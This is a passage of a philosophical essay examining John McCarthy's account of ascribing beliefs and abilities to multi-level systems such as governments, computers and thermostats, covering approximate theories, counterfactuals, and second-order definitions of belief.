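# Relatively meaningful sentences: ascribing beliefs to systems with several levels of organisation

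## Systems with several levels, and sentences about what they believe

People ascribe beliefs, wants and abilities not only to individual human beings but also to many other things, such as governments, committees, dogs and chess programs. An *ascription* is any statement that a system has some mental state. Most philosophical work on ascriptions is about when they are true. A prior question is whether some ascriptions are true or false only when we describe the system in a particular vocabulary, and are neither when we describe it in more or less detail.

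The sentence "the government believes the treaty will hold" is ordinary English, and a diplomat may rely on it when making plans, but several different things could make it true. The prime minister may expect the treaty to hold, or most of the cabinet may. Every ministry may work from an assessment that says the treaty will hold, whatever its staff privately think. Or the state may act as though the treaty were safe, by pulling troops back from the border and signing twenty-year contracts, even though no official has ever considered the question. Some of these can be true while others are false, so someone with a full record of what each official thought, wrote and did might still not know whether to call the sentence true.

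In *Concepts Meaningful in Approximate Theories*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) jotted down the beliefs and goals of a government as a possible example of a concept that has a meaning only within an approximate theory, roughly a theory that covers some aspects of the world and leaves out the rest. He thought such concepts were very common. McCarthy helped to found artificial intelligence as a field, and his interest in the question was practical. A program that plans trips will have to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline reservation computers, so somebody has to work out what such ascriptions mean.

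### Levels in a computer

A *level of organisation* is a stage at which the parts of a system form larger working units. Computers give the clearest examples, and *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes their levels from the bottom up. At the lowest level, a transistor's chemical composition and the geometry of the electric fields inside it determine its properties as a circuit element. An engineer combines transistors in small circuits and powers them in a standard way to make logic elements. These are the AND gate, whose output is on only when both of its inputs are on, the OR and NOT gates, and the flip-flop, which can store one binary digit because it stays in one of two states until a signal changes it. The designer uses logic elements to build a machine that obeys an *order code*, the set of basic instructions now called machine code. Someone writing a compiler,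 which translates programs from a higher-level language, works with the order code and need not think about ANDs and ORs. Someone who writes in the higher-level language need not know the order code either.

Suppose a banking program has set a variable called *balance* to 100. The programmer needs to know only that value, while the hardware designer sees a row of flip-flops, some on and some off, and the circuit engineer sees voltages at many points. Each uses a different *level of description*, meaning a vocabulary and the set of states one can distinguish with it. If a voltage drifts very slightly, the machine enters a new state for the circuit engineer but stays in the same state for the programmer. The finer description gives the machine's lower-level state, which corresponds to an upper-level state in the coarser description.

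Singling out one description as the real one would be a mistake. McCarthy (1976) considered a program that recognises a dog in a television picture, and the old puzzle of whether an observer sees the dog or only a brown patch. In his view, a proper theory of such a program has to relate its internal state both to the dog and to the copy of the picture in its memory.

How far nature divides into levels is disputed. According to *Refining the levels metaphor*, talk of levels strictly needs only a set of items and a criterion for ranking them, and the criterion varies, since cells are at a higher level than molecules in one sense and high-school seniors are above juniors in another. In *Our World Isn’t Organized into Levels*, Potochnik finds drawbacks both in attempts to make the notion precise and in the looser view that it is a useful heuristic. The question about belief still stands because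 it needs only levels of description, and people do describe the same computer or cabinet in finer and coarser terms. But phrases such as "the level below the government" are less definite than they sound.

### Complete and incomplete levels

A user of an upper level of a computer can ignore the lower levels, because the values of the upper-level variables completely determine what happens at that level. To work out what a program will print, one needs only the program and its inputs, not facts about flip-flops. By contrast, McCarthy held that when we ascribe mental structure to human beings or goals to a society, we always get a highly incomplete system. Upper-level observations and laws are not enough to predict upper-level behaviour, even where the lower level is fully determinate.

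Suppose that the government believes the treaty will hold and wants to save money, and that governments generally cut defence spending when they feel safe. Whether it cuts the army this year may still depend on a minister's illness or a quarrel over which barracks to close, and a description by beliefs and goals includes neither. In a rough note on the same theme, McCarthy (1975) called constructing upper levels from lower ones "dereduction". He wrote that we do it all the time in computing, but that in general it is only partial and leaves an indeterminate machine, so we also have to think at the basic level.

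Computer levels are complete because engineers made them so, and they stay complete only while the hardware works. McCarthy's 1979 paper mentions that operating systems often compute a checksum of themselves every few minutes to make sure that no malfunction has altered them. A programmer whose program has just failed because of a faulty flip-flop can no longer ignore flip-flops. The computer and the cabinet therefore differ only in degree, though the difference is large, since programmers need to consider the lower level only in exceptional cases and students of cabinets need to do so nearly every day. Anyone who works with an incomplete level has to keep turning to lower levels for missing facts, and upper-level words may lose their meaning in the process.

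### Why ascribe beliefs to a program at all

Someone with a program's complete listing can find out how it will behave in any environment by simulating the program and environment together, without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy chose this case because it raises the issue most sharply, and he gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to the program anyway.

The program's listing does not show what state the program is in at a given moment, and the facts one can gather about that state may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals. Simulating the program may be a billion times too slow, or may require starting conditions and laws of the environment that nobody has in a suitable form, but one can sometimes predict the effects of a belief without a computer. Ascribing beliefs and goals may also yield general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations could establish.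 Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the details of the listing. They are probably close to the structure the designer had in mind, so a maintainer can diagnose a fault as a false belief and then look for the mechanism that produced it. A difference in beliefs may be the best way to express how the program differs from another, actual or hypothetical.

McCarthy used the example of time-sharing systems, which divide one computer among many users. If a user's program does not start, the system may believe that the user does not want to run it, has just had a turn, or has used up his quota. A maintainer can often test these guesses with surprisingly little understanding of the system's internal workings.

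All six reasons are epistemological, in that they concern limits on what we can find out and calculate. A thought experiment in the same paper makes it hard to maintain that they therefore tell us only about ourselves, and that an observer with full knowledge of the bottom level would drop the ascriptions. It is set in Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off, and its state and those of its eight neighbours determine its next state. Patterns in this grid can work as computers, and can even reproduce themselves. In the thought experiment, many such computers are robots that share the grid and know both its rule and its exact starting state. They still cannot foresee what the others will do, because a simulation of the world from inside it runs more slowly than the world. (A robot that could predict its own future could also disobey the prediction.)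 McCarthy claimed that a successful robot would need to ascribe purposes and beliefs to the others, though he admitted that he had no idea how to prove this mathematically.

McCarthy calls an ascription *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about a machine as it expresses about a person. It is *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it. It is perhaps never *logically required*, even for human beings, though a reasonably brief statement of what one actually knows may require it. An ascription can be legitimate without being very useful. McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe to a thermostat the belief that the room is too cold, but saw very modest benefit in doing so, since we understand thermostats well without it. Ascriptions are most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.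 He did not welcome every ascription, and in McCarthy (1983) he called it silly to bash a computer terminal because "this terminal hates me".

An ascription can be legitimate and useful and still have no counterpart in a finer description. In a letter to colleagues, McCarthy (1977) wrote that a definition relative to an approximate theory may be useful even if nobody can define the concept in the world itself or in a more refined theory.

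### Supervenience and counterfactuals

The upper level of a system *supervenes* on the lower when two systems cannot differ at the upper level without also differing at the lower. If two identical machines run the banking program and hold different values for *balance*, some flip-flop in one must differ from its counterpart in the other. But two machines can match at the upper level and have little in common at the lower, because engineers can build the same information-processing system out of relays or gates. McCarthy (1975), in *Notes on Counterfactual Conditional*, described a related idea, in which a less detailed theory is a homomorphic image of a more detailed one, meaning a simplified copy that merges some states and preserves the relations among the rest.

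Few people would deny that a government's beliefs supervene on its officials, their papers and their surroundings. This is a problem for the idea that the treaty sentence has no meaning at the lower level. If the lower-level facts fix whether the government believes something, one could in principle list every lower-level state in which it does, and offer the list as the sentence's lower-level meaning. McCarthy answered in the 1979 paper that such definitions will often seem arbitrary even where they are possible, because people have only ever used the concept within the coarser theory. But this does not prove that the list gets the meaning wrong.

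A *counterfactual* is a sentence about what would have happened if something had been different. McCarthy (1977) considered the sentence that Stanford University would be in Oregon if it were 500 miles further north. One can check this on a map by measuring 500 miles north from the university, which assumes that the university moves and everything else stays the same. But someone could object that Leland Stanford might have had enough political power to shift the state border and keep his university in California. Many different histories would put the university 500 miles further north, and the sentence does not specify which one.

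Many mental words involve counterfactuals. On McCarthy's analysis, an action is deliberate if it would have been different had the agent's intentions been different. The claim that a government *could* have left a treaty is also about something that did not happen. If the counterfactual has a definite meaning only within a simplified picture, so does the ascription. In 1979, every case McCarthy knew of in which a concept depends on an approximate theory involved counterfactuals, though he allowed that this might not always be so. It is therefore an open question whether a plain ascription of belief, with no "could" or "would" in it, also depends on an approximate theory.

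### False, unknown, ambiguous, or without truth conditions

Someone who objects to "the government believes the treaty will hold" may have any of four complaints, and they are easy to confuse.

The sentence may be false, as when the cabinet has concluded that the other side will withdraw by spring and told the ministries to prepare. It may also be true or false without outsiders knowing which, as when the cabinet has reached a view but the minutes are secret and the ministers will not talk. Or the sentence may be ambiguous, because "the government" can mean the cabinet or the whole civil service, and perhaps the cabinet expects the treaty to hold while the civil service does not. The speaker can resolve the ambiguity by explaining which he meant.

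The country can also be described solely in terms of individual officials and what each of them thinks, says and signs. Some expect the treaty to hold, some do not, and most have never thought about it. That vocabulary has no rule for which mix of individual opinions amounts to a belief of the government. More evidence would not help, because the record is already complete, and neither would asking the speaker what he meant, if he meant only what people ordinarily mean. On this diagnosis, the sentence has no truth conditions at the level of individual officials, which means that nothing at that level would make it true or false.

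The same complaint applies to less controversial cases. McCarthy (1980) observed in *Notes on Approximate Theories* that it makes no sense to ask for the address of Washington, D.C. Buildings in the city have addresses, but the city itself has none, not even an unknown one. Defining the location of every extended object as the position of its centre of mass would assume more physics than a user of the ordinary concept usually knows. In the 1975 notes, he imagined a model whose only components are the latitude and longitude of each city. Within that model, it is meaningless to claim that a cyclist could get from Los Angeles to Denver in a day if Los Angeles were only 50 miles from New York, because the condition gives a distance without specifying where either city would be. This did not trouble him, since he was not trying to make a single model in which every counterfactual has a meaning.

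The claim to test is that some mental ascriptions are *relatively meaningful*, which means that they have definite truth conditions within one level of description, or one theory, and none outside it. McCarthy's own phrase was "partially meaningful concept", which he applied to many and perhaps most common-sense concepts. The claim here covers only mental ascriptions, but it is strict about levels. Ordinary speech challenges it because, as McCarthy noted in 1980, everyday reasoning discusses the attitudes of nations, groups and individuals together. For example, "The minister resigned because the government believed the treaty would hold" is good English and may well be true. It is hard to see how it could be true if "the government believed" had no meaning when used alongside talk about ministers.

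## McCarthy's account: meaning within an approximate theory

To claim that a sentence has a meaning in one description and none in another, we need an exact account of how the two descriptions are related. McCarthy sketched one in the 1979 paper. He started from the commonplace that most scientific concepts get their definitions from whole theories, which scientists accept because they fit a large collection of phenomena. He proposed to define mental concepts in the same way, with a restriction that he thought less important in science: a mental concept is meaningful only in its theory, and nobody can define it more precisely than the theory permits. He called this a *definition relative to an approximate theory*. (The version to read is the one in Martin Ringle's 1979 collection *Philosophical Perspectives in Artificial Intelligence*. In a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, McCarthy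 (1986) explained that the Stanford memo was garbled because his secretary had printed the wrong file.)

### A detailed theory and an approximate one

In physics, one theory usually approximates another when their numerical results are close. McCarthy thought this notion of approximation was misleading for concepts like intentional action, and his definition contains no measure of closeness.

Let T be a detailed theory whose variable s stands for the state of the world, and let T' be an approximate theory with its own state variable s'. In the treaty example, s could be a complete record of what every official thinks, says and signs, while s' describes the government as a single actor with a few beliefs, goals and options. The predicate atp(s, T') is true when T' is applicable to the world in state s. In the middle of a coup there may be no single government to describe, and atp(s, T') is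 then false. The relation corr(s, s') holds when s' corresponds to s. The first formula connects the two:

∀s (atp(s, T') → ∃s' corr(s, s'))

In words, whenever T' is applicable to a state of the world, at least one state of T' corresponds to that state. The second formula concerns quantities that both theories can express:

∀s ∀s' (corr(s, s') → f1(s) = f1'(s'))

Here f1 computes some quantity from the detailed state, and f1' computes its counterpart from the approximate state. The formula means the two results are equal whenever the states correspond. For example, f1 might count the soldiers at the border from their individual postings, while f1' reads the total from the summary. The same holds for f2 and f2', and so on.

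T' may also have functions g1', g2' and so on that match no function of s, and McCarthy's account treats concepts such as intention and ability as functions of this kind. Suppose g1' is 1 in the states of T' where the government could have left the treaty, and 0 in the others. T' has rules about what an actor with given options can do, so it gives g1' a value in each of its states, but T contains no function to compare that value with. Neither formula mentions g1', and whatever meaning g1' has comes from its connections with the other terms of T'.

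The formulas leave open whether the upper level supervenes on the lower. The first guarantees at least one corresponding s' but does not rule out two. If one detailed state corresponds to two approximate states, the second formula requires them to agree on f1', since both values equal f1(s), but nothing requires them to agree on g1'. If they differ on g1', the detailed facts do not fix whether the government could have left. If every s has exactly one s', we can define the missing function by letting g1(s) be the value of g1' at that s'. This function gives the list of lower-level states that a defender of supervenience would offer. It also shows why McCarthy expected such definitions to seem arbitrary, because it uses g1' and the correspondence to group detailed states that someone working only in T would have no reason to group.

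### Changing one component of a state

To apply McCarthy's test for a deliberate action, we need to know when it is true that the action would have been different if the agent's intentions had been different. His solution was to treat the relevant part of reality as a *Cartesian product*. A state is then a list of values, one for each component, and every combination of values is a possible state. We can therefore change one value, keep the rest, and always get exactly one state. The world is not usually divided into components like this, but an approximate model of it may be.

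McCarthy illustrated this with a theory A that has three quantities, x, y and z, and a fourth, u = f(x, y, z), where f(1,1,1) = 3 and f(2,1,1) = 5. Suppose x, y and z are all 1, so u is 3. Within A, the sentence "if x were 2, then u would be 5" is true, because the condition means changing x to 2 and leaving y and z at 1.

Now suppose that x, y and z depend on the state of the real world, and that u = f(x, y, z) is a law of nature. Someone could accept the law and still reject the counterfactual, because they think that if x were 2, y would be 3. McCarthy did not specify f any further, but 2x + yz fits both of his values, and under that formula u would then be 7. This person and someone who accepts the counterfactual agree on the law and on every actual value, and disagree only about what to hold fixed when x changes. The division of A into components, not the state of the world, determines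 what to hold fixed.

McCarthy allowed two ways to treat the sentence outside A. If A has a sufficiently preferred status, we may take the sentence's meaning in A as its general meaning. Otherwise, it may be better to regard the sentence as defined solely in A, or *syncategorematic*, a logician's term for an expression that has no meaning by itself. Only the second treatment makes the sentence relatively meaningful in the strict sense.

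In a later note, *Counterfactuals and Approximate Theories*, McCarthy (1986) used geometry to show which counterfactuals get a clear meaning. For a point P with coordinates x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3, the sentence "if x were 7, the distance from the origin would be 20" is false, since the distance would be √(7² + 2² + 3²) = √62, or about 7.9. By contrast, he saw no apparent way to give a truth value to the claim that P would be 10 away from the origin if it were 5 away from the point (2,2,2). Every point on a sphere meets that condition, and the coordinates give no reason to choose one.

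His choice of numbers was unlucky, because it makes the sentence false whichever point on the sphere we choose. The point (2,2,2) is √12, or about 3.5, from the origin, so no point on the sphere is more than about 8.5 from the origin. If we replace 10 with √37, about 6.1, the difficulty is real, because only some points on the sphere are at that distance. It disappears if we describe P by its distance and direction from (2,2,2), since changing the distance to 5 while keeping the direction puts P exactly √37 from the origin. So a counterfactual can lack a truth value in one set of coordinates and have one in another. It can also have a truth value without any preferred coordinates, provided that every way of filling in the details gives the same result. An ascription that rests on a counterfactual depends on an approximate theory only where different ways of filling in the details would give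 different answers.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis gave the best-known philosophical account of counterfactuals. Roughly, a counterfactual is true if its consequent is true in the closest possible world where its condition holds. McCarthy complained that this account gives no way to find the closest world, and that its supposed applications in AI used small finite models instead. He conceded that the account could be made to give his second geometrical sentence a truth value, but he did not need all counterfactuals to be meaningful.

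McCarthy's account is more similar to Stalnaker and Lewis's than his tone suggests. Theirs requires the facts and a measure of closeness, while his requires the facts and an approximate theory, so both leave something to be chosen. McCarthy's account has the advantage that people use their approximate theories for many other purposes, and so can have evidence for them that no single counterfactual provides.

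### The ski instructors

A beginner falls while turning. One ski instructor says the beginner would not have fallen if he had bent his knees, and another replies that his real mistake was failing to put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree about which of them was right. It is not obvious how they can do this, since the film shows only what happened, not what would have happened if he had skied differently.

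McCarthy (1975), in *Definitions Relative to an Approximate Theory*, argued that the instructors' sentences are assertions within a theory the instructors share, and are not directly about the world. The theory treats the skier's will, his body and his surroundings as interacting automata. An automaton is a device whose next state depends on its present state and its inputs. To find out what would have happened with bent knees, in the theory we disconnect the skier's will from his body and feed the body a different command from outside. What the pupil should practise next may depend on the answer.

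In the 1986 note, McCarthy described the theory in more detail, representing the skier as a collection of masses with joints. The skier shifts his mass by moving his joints as he goes down the slope, and the slope and these movements together determine his progress. The theory implies that he may fall if he makes some movements and that he will not if he makes others, and for the rest it implies neither. It also does not predict which movements he will make. The instructors can see the slope and the actual movements on the film, replace part of the movement with bent knees, and work out the result. They do not need to consider what would have led this beginner to bend his knees, such as an earlier lesson or a better night's sleep.

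In the 1979 paper, McCarthy claimed that the instructors' decision may be rigorous within the theory. That claim is limited because the theory implies nothing about some movements, and he had already allowed in 1975 that a theory of skiing might not give a definite answer. A sentence can belong to a theory and still be neither true nor false in it if the theory leaves the outcome open.

More seriously, a physicist could object that bent knees are as easy to describe in physics as in a ski school, so one could in principle simulate every physically possible way the beginner might have bent his knees at that turn. If he stayed upright in all of them, the counterfactual would be true in the detailed theory as well, much as the sentence about the distance of 10 was false for every point on the sphere. McCarthy's case is stronger if the outcomes differ. In some simulations, bending his knees makes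 the beginner lose his balance, and the instructors ignore these because they share a concept of how a skier bends his knees in a turn. The detailed theory can be used to describe all these movements, but it has no such rule for choosing which ones to consider.

### What an agent can do, and does deliberately or freely

Replacing an automaton's outputs also gives a definition of ability, which McCarthy had worked out in 1969 with Patrick Hayes, another AI researcher. To find out whether Automaton 1 can put Automaton 3 into state 5 at time 10, we remove Automaton 1's outputs and supply inputs from outside the system in their place. If some sequence of these inputs would produce the result, then Automaton 1 can do it, even if we can prove that it will not emit the necessary outputs. McCarthy added in his 1976 draft, as a point missing from the joint paper, that modelling a situation by a particular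 system of automata is an approximation, so a sentence with "can" in it does not necessarily translate into a single assertion about the real world.

McCarthy's example in the draft was his own statement that he could go skiing the next day but did not intend to, because he wanted to finish the paper. The statement has a precise meaning in a theory that treats him and his environment as collections of automata, and it may convey useful information. But we cannot interpret it directly as a statement about the world, because nobody can say in which total configurations of the world his attempt to ski should be tested. McCarthy concluded that the statement is true in a sense that depends essentially on the approximate theory, and that we should accept this as normal.

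Deliberate action fits the same pattern. A purposeful movement depends on what the person intended, unlike a random twitch, which would have occurred anyway. The test requires a theory in which intentions are a separate component, so that we can change them without changing the rest of the person.

To define free action, the 1979 paper assumes a theory that ascribes beliefs to beings and in which they do what they believe will advance their goals. A belief of the form "I should do X now" triggers the action. The action was free if the being would not have performed it had that belief been changed to "I shouldn't do X now". McCarthy stressed that the theory must define the change of a single belief, but need not define what the state of the world would be if that belief were different.

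If someone pushes a man off a pier, the man's fall is not a free action, because he would have fallen whatever he believed. If he hands his wallet to a robber who is pointing a gun at him, the definition makes this a free action, since he would have kept the wallet had he believed that he should. Many people would call that action forced. McCarthy did not claim that his definition was complete, because moralists also want to know whether a choice deserves praise or blame. A second difficulty is that the man believes he should hand over the wallet because he believes that the gun is loaded and wants to live. The test changes his belief about what he should do while holding those reasons fixed. An opponent can object, as with x and y, that if the man had reached the other conclusion, his reasons would have been different too.

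McCarthy used the same idea to defend older introspective psychologists, who had divided the mind into a will, an intellect and other components. Behaviourists and positivists had dismissed these components as meaningless, but McCarthy answered that they might have precise definitions within a suitable approximate theory. He also thought the philosopher Gilbert Ryle was wrong to oppose, in 1949, defining mental qualities by the states of a machine, because Ryle implicitly required definitions in terms of the state of the world.

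### Questions within a theory and questions about it

McCarthy hoped that relative definitions would help separate two kinds of dispute. *Internal* questions arise within an approximate theory and are likely to be technical, with answers people can agree on. The *external* question is whether the theory as a whole is justified. For example, once we have accepted a way of dividing an agent into beliefs and goals, whether a particular action was free is an internal question, though people can still argue about whether to accept the division.

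The terms *internal* and *external* come from Rudolf Carnap's essay *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950). An internal question is asked within a linguistic framework, a way of speaking with its own rules. Whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred is internal to the framework of numbers, and a proof answers it. Philosophers who ask whether numbers really exist, before accepting the framework, are asking an external question. Carnap held that this question has no true or false answer and is a matter of deciding, on practical grounds, whether to speak in that way. McCarthy did not refer to Carnap when he drew the distinction, but elsewhere in the paper he named Carnap's views as the most sympathetic to his own and cited the 1956 edition of *Meaning and Necessity*, which reprints the essay.

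McCarthy, unlike Carnap, thinks the external question can be partly scientific, because evidence can support one approximate theory over another. Two historians might agree to count the conclusions in the cabinet minutes as the government's beliefs. They can then settle the internal question of whether the government believed the treaty would hold by reading the minutes. A third historian, who counts only what the government acted on, can accept their reading of the minutes but dispute their theory, arguing that hers better predicts what governments do.

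### How strong the claim was, from 1975 to 2000

McCarthy's claim of meaninglessness weakened over time. In 1975 he held that the sentence about bent knees has no meaning as a sentence about the world, because one cannot define its meaning in terms of what is observable at the time. In the 1976 draft, and still in a draft of January 1977, he gave a milder description: the statement is meaningful as long as nobody examines it too closely, but its whole meaning "seems to disintegrate" when we go beyond the approximate theory. In the 1979 paper he was more cautious again, allowing a counterfactual to keep its meaning outside the theory if the theory is good enough.

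In his March 1980 notes on "partially meaningful concepts", McCarthy wrote that anyone who tries to define a common-sense concept formally has to make distinctions its ordinary users have never heard of, and that new examples then require further distinctions. Often one cannot even write axioms for the concept that are consistent with known physics. He did not think this prevents a formal treatment, since the concept's proper domain is an approximate theory. By July he was arguing that such concepts lose their meaning when someone refines the theory, and that philosophers who try to explicate causality in general are doomed to useless hair-splitting.

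McCarthy (1983) applied this directly to belief in *Ascriptionism*. Ascriptionism is the doctrine that things have mental properties only in the sense that we can usefully ascribe such properties to them. A child says of his dog, "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand." The child has no definition of thinking. He ascribes the belief because it helps him make sense of what he observes, just as a physicist ascribes momentum. He is surer that the dog has the belief than of how the dog came to have it or what the dog will do next. McCarthy thought one could probably set up cases in which the child's answer would depend on some earlier event that the child would later call irrelevant. He inferred that no rule of the form "X believes Y if and only if ..." governs how we ascribe beliefs, and that students of belief should look at its central cases and leave the boundaries alone.

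The argument is weaker than it looks, because McCarthy reported no experiments, and the results he expected would show only that "believes" has no sharp boundary. "Bald" has no sharp boundary either, and nobody concludes that baldness is meaningful only within a theory. The doctrine is also hard to reconcile with the 1979 paper, in which McCarthy treated ascribing a belief to a thermostat as legitimate but of little use. If things have beliefs only to the extent that ascribing them is useful, a thermostat barely has any.

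McCarthy's conference paper *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* (2000) distinguishes two ways in which a concept can be approximate. A child's concept of a lemon approximates a natural kind, and the child can improve it by learning more about lemons. Courts, by contrast, refine the concept of taxable income by defining more of it, and past a certain point there is no further truth about it for economists to discover. In a footnote the year before, McCarthy (1999) had distinguished a third possibility, a concept that is *intrinsically approximate*, which neither nature nor human convention fully defines. The 2000 paper includes "X believes P" among its approximate concepts because both the criterion for believing and the object of the belief are inexact.

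The same paper qualifies the earlier claims with an example. The sentence "People climbed Mount Everest in 1953" is definitely true, even though nobody has settled which rocks and ice belong to the mountain. More detail about the rocks does not deprive the sentence of meaning, because the climbers reached the top on any reasonable view of where the mountain ends. A concept can therefore be approximate while many sentences that contain it are true or false at every level of detail, so showing that belief is an approximate concept is not enough to show that an ascription of belief is relatively meaningful.

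McCarthy also gave a way to connect a coarse theory with a finer one where no exact definition is available. In the blocks world, a toy domain of blocks on a table long used in AI research, the simple theory describes only whether one block is on another. A real block may be partly on and partly off. He therefore used two conditions on the real situation, one sufficient for asserting that the block is on the other and one sufficient for denying it. The conditions need not be negations of each other, so in some positions neither holds and we cannot justify either statement.

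The treaty sentence could be handled in this way. If every minister expects the treaty to hold and every order is based on that expectation, we may assert that the government believes it will hold. If the ministers all expect the reverse and the orders reflect that, we may deny it. Only the mixed cases would have no answer. Anyone who makes the stricter claim that the sentence has no truth conditions at the level of officials has to explain why the clear cases do not count.

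Computers served earlier as the model of complete levels, but McCarthy's 2000 paper gives an example in which the digital level is incomplete. It describes a flip-flop whose behaviour is defined only when its two inputs are opposite. When the inputs are the same, the manufacturer does not specify what will happen or promise that two flip-flops will behave alike. The theory of such circuits is approximate, and no more exact theory exists in purely digital terms. An electronic theory exists, but in it each flip-flop differs from the next and changes as it ages.

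The paper's most formal passage represents reality by a huge number of yes-or-no variables, perhaps as many as there are molecules in a few grams of gas, and treats a modest number of observations as functions of them. An approximate theory computes what we want to know from the observations, and its answers are correct if reality is in a "lucky" state, which we may or may not be able to detect. Here everything we want to know is itself a function of reality, so nothing plays the part of g', on which the 1979 definition depends. McCarthy admitted that he had no useful theories of this kind, and he described the whole paper as exploratory. Parmar (2002), in *Formalizing Approximate Objects and Theories*, later reported initial results on a formal treatment.

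### Beliefs without counterfactuals, and components that are only local

In July 1980 McCarthy was still asking whether every concept meaningful only in an approximate theory depends on counterfactuals, as all his early examples did. His examples from 2000 are more varied, but the concepts of a lemon and a mountain are only inexact, and he did not show that sentences about them lose their meaning in a finer theory. His examples therefore support relative meaning for sentences with "could have", "deliberately" and "freely". They support it for a plain ascription such as "the government believes the treaty will hold" only if believing something is partly a matter of what one would do in other circumstances. Many philosophers hold that view, but McCarthy did not rely on it, and in the 1979 paper he preferred to define mental qualities by a system's internal structure.

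The July notes record another limit. Hayes suggested that a space of states may have a product structure only locally, and McCarthy agreed. For example, over most of the globe we can change either latitude or longitude and keep the other fixed, but at the North Pole changing the longitude does not change the place, and "ten degrees further east" picks out nothing. Similarly, we can imagine that a minister expected rain tomorrow and otherwise believed just what he did. But if we imagine that he thought the other country did not exist, we must also change his beliefs about its ambassador, its army and the treaty, and the theory does not determine how.

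An ascription can therefore have a clear meaning for small departures from the actual state and lose it for large ones, even at the same level of description. In 2000, McCarthy similarly called "what if another car had come over the hill when you passed" much less approximate than "what if wishes were horses". But he thought some counterfactuals with far-fetched conditions could still have a clear meaning. In the July notes he proposed an approximate theory in which "if 4 were a prime, then 2 × 4 would be prime" is false. One could get this result by treating each number's classification as a separate component, so that counting 4 as a prime leaves 8 classified as not prime.

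### Which approximate theory to adopt

The definition doesn't determine which approximate theory we should use. If a sentence is true in one theory and false in another, it seems anyone could defend any ascription by choosing a theory to suit it.

McCarthy replied that experience supports some approximate theories and not others. The two ski instructors had different experiences but arrived at theories similar enough that they often agree about why a beginner fell. In *Approximate theories*, notes from December 1986, McCarthy (1986) added that a theory's many correspondences with reality validate it as a whole, though its individual sentences about causes may not be independently testable. He thought that what people can observe and do also limits which theories are suitable. Ski instructors cannot see or directly change what goes on inside a skier, so a theory about knees and weight suits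 them, and one about nerve signals would not. In the 1976 draft, he had suggested more boldly that a theory of himself as a system of automata may have an objectively preferred status, because any other theory that predicted his actions and mental states might be enormously more complex.

This answers the charge that any theory is as good as any other. A theory of skiing in which hat colour causes falls would soon fail. But we can check against reality only the functions that the approximate theory shares with the detailed one, and mental concepts are not among them. The two ways of describing the point P give the same position for every point in space, so no measurement can favour either, but they give different answers about what would be true if P were further from (2,2,2). Two theories of a person or a government could likewise agree on everything observable but divide the system into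 different components.

The instructors can avoid this problem by telling the next pupil to bend his knees and change nothing else. If that works on pupil after pupil, they have good reason to treat the knees as a separate component. But nobody can change a government's belief about a treaty and keep its other beliefs, its officials and their papers as they were. Two historical theories might therefore fit every troop movement and every signature equally well, yet differ on whether the government could have left the treaty. Experience alone would not decide between them, and any further reason to prefer one would have to come from comparing the two schemes of ascription as wholes. McCarthy meant his other new tool, the second-order definition, to supply tests for that comparison.

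## How a belief ascription is judged within one level

Someone who has chosen a level of description must still work out which beliefs the system has at that level, and so needs a way to tell a good set of ascriptions from a bad one. The two historians with rival theories of a government face this problem, and so does an engineer with a faulty thermostat.

### Judging a scheme as a whole

McCarthy preferred *structural* definitions of belief, which refer to a system's internal state, to *behavioural* ones, which refer only to what the system does or would do. He found behavioural definitions awkward because one mental quality can hide another. For example, someone may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. He also thought a behaviourist who tried to understand a computer by defining each of its qualities separately would fail, because one has to postulate the memory, the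 arithmetic unit and the control structure together before one can predict anything.

Someone who knows a machine's design can write a *first-order* structural definition of its beliefs, a predicate B(s,p) that is true when the machine believes the sentence p in state s. For example, a cash machine might store a digit that is 1 whenever the account is empty. B(s, "the account is empty") would then be true for every state s in which that digit is 1. The machine need not contain the sentence. We choose the language for our own convenience, so we can state the beliefs of dogs, corporations and thermostats in English without supposing that they use it.

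That predicate works for one machine. A general definition would be a predicate B(W,M,s,p) for any machine M in any world W, which McCarthy thought impossible to give. He had no proof, but there is a reason in his reply to the philosopher Donald Davidson. Relays and gates can do the same work, so the states in which different systems believe that an account is empty may have nothing physical in common. Davidson had argued in 1973 that we could not define an artificial man's mental qualities physically even if we knew every detail of his structure. McCarthy accepted this for first-order definitions but did not think it applied to second-order ones.

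A *second-order definition* of belief is a predicate β(W,M,B) that is true when the predicate B is a good account of what M believes in W. Because β applies to B itself, we judge a whole scheme of ascriptions at once. B is good if it agrees with our ideas of what M would believe, whether or not those beliefs are true.

The 1979 paper has seven criteria for a good scheme:

1. The beliefs in each state include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of them.
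2. Beliefs change in a reasonable way, and not too rapidly. New ones follow from old ones, or arrive as observations or messages.
3. The beliefs are as consistent as possible, though we may sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent ones.
4. Some beliefs express goals ("It would be good if ..."), and the machine does what it believes will achieve them. The more behaviour we can explain in this way, the better.
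5. If the machine makes assertions, they are among its beliefs, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.
6. Where appropriate, the machine has beliefs about itself, such as that it does not know how to fly to Boston.
7. The scheme is economical. We prefer fewer beliefs that change less, provided they account for the behaviour and the internal changes, and we prefer a scheme that fits a family of machines to one that fits a single machine.

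The last criterion stops us from ascribing beliefs to a stone. A stone does nothing, so a scheme that ascribes no beliefs to it explains as much as any other. McCarthy expected further work to make the criteria more precise, but thought they should stay rather vague. He gave them no weights, so they don't determine whether to prefer a scheme that describes a man as inconsistent or one that describes him as a liar.

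More than one scheme may pass. McCarthy's rule for a single belief is that a system believes p in state s provided that every reasonably good scheme ascribes p to it in that state. In symbols:

believes(s,p) ↔ ∀B (β(W,M,B) → B(s,p))

Taken literally, the rule implies that the system believes everything if no scheme passes, because the right-hand side is then trivially true. McCarthy noted that a second-order definition cannot guarantee that any scheme meets it, so the rule should also require that at least one does.

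### The thermostat

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the temperature on the dial and off when it is a degree above. Between those points it leaves the heat as it is. In his simplest scheme, the thermostat can believe only that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its goal is for the room to be OK. The scheme gives it no belief about whether the heat is on. The scheme does well on the criteria because the beliefs are consistent, come from observation, and lead to action that serves the goal.

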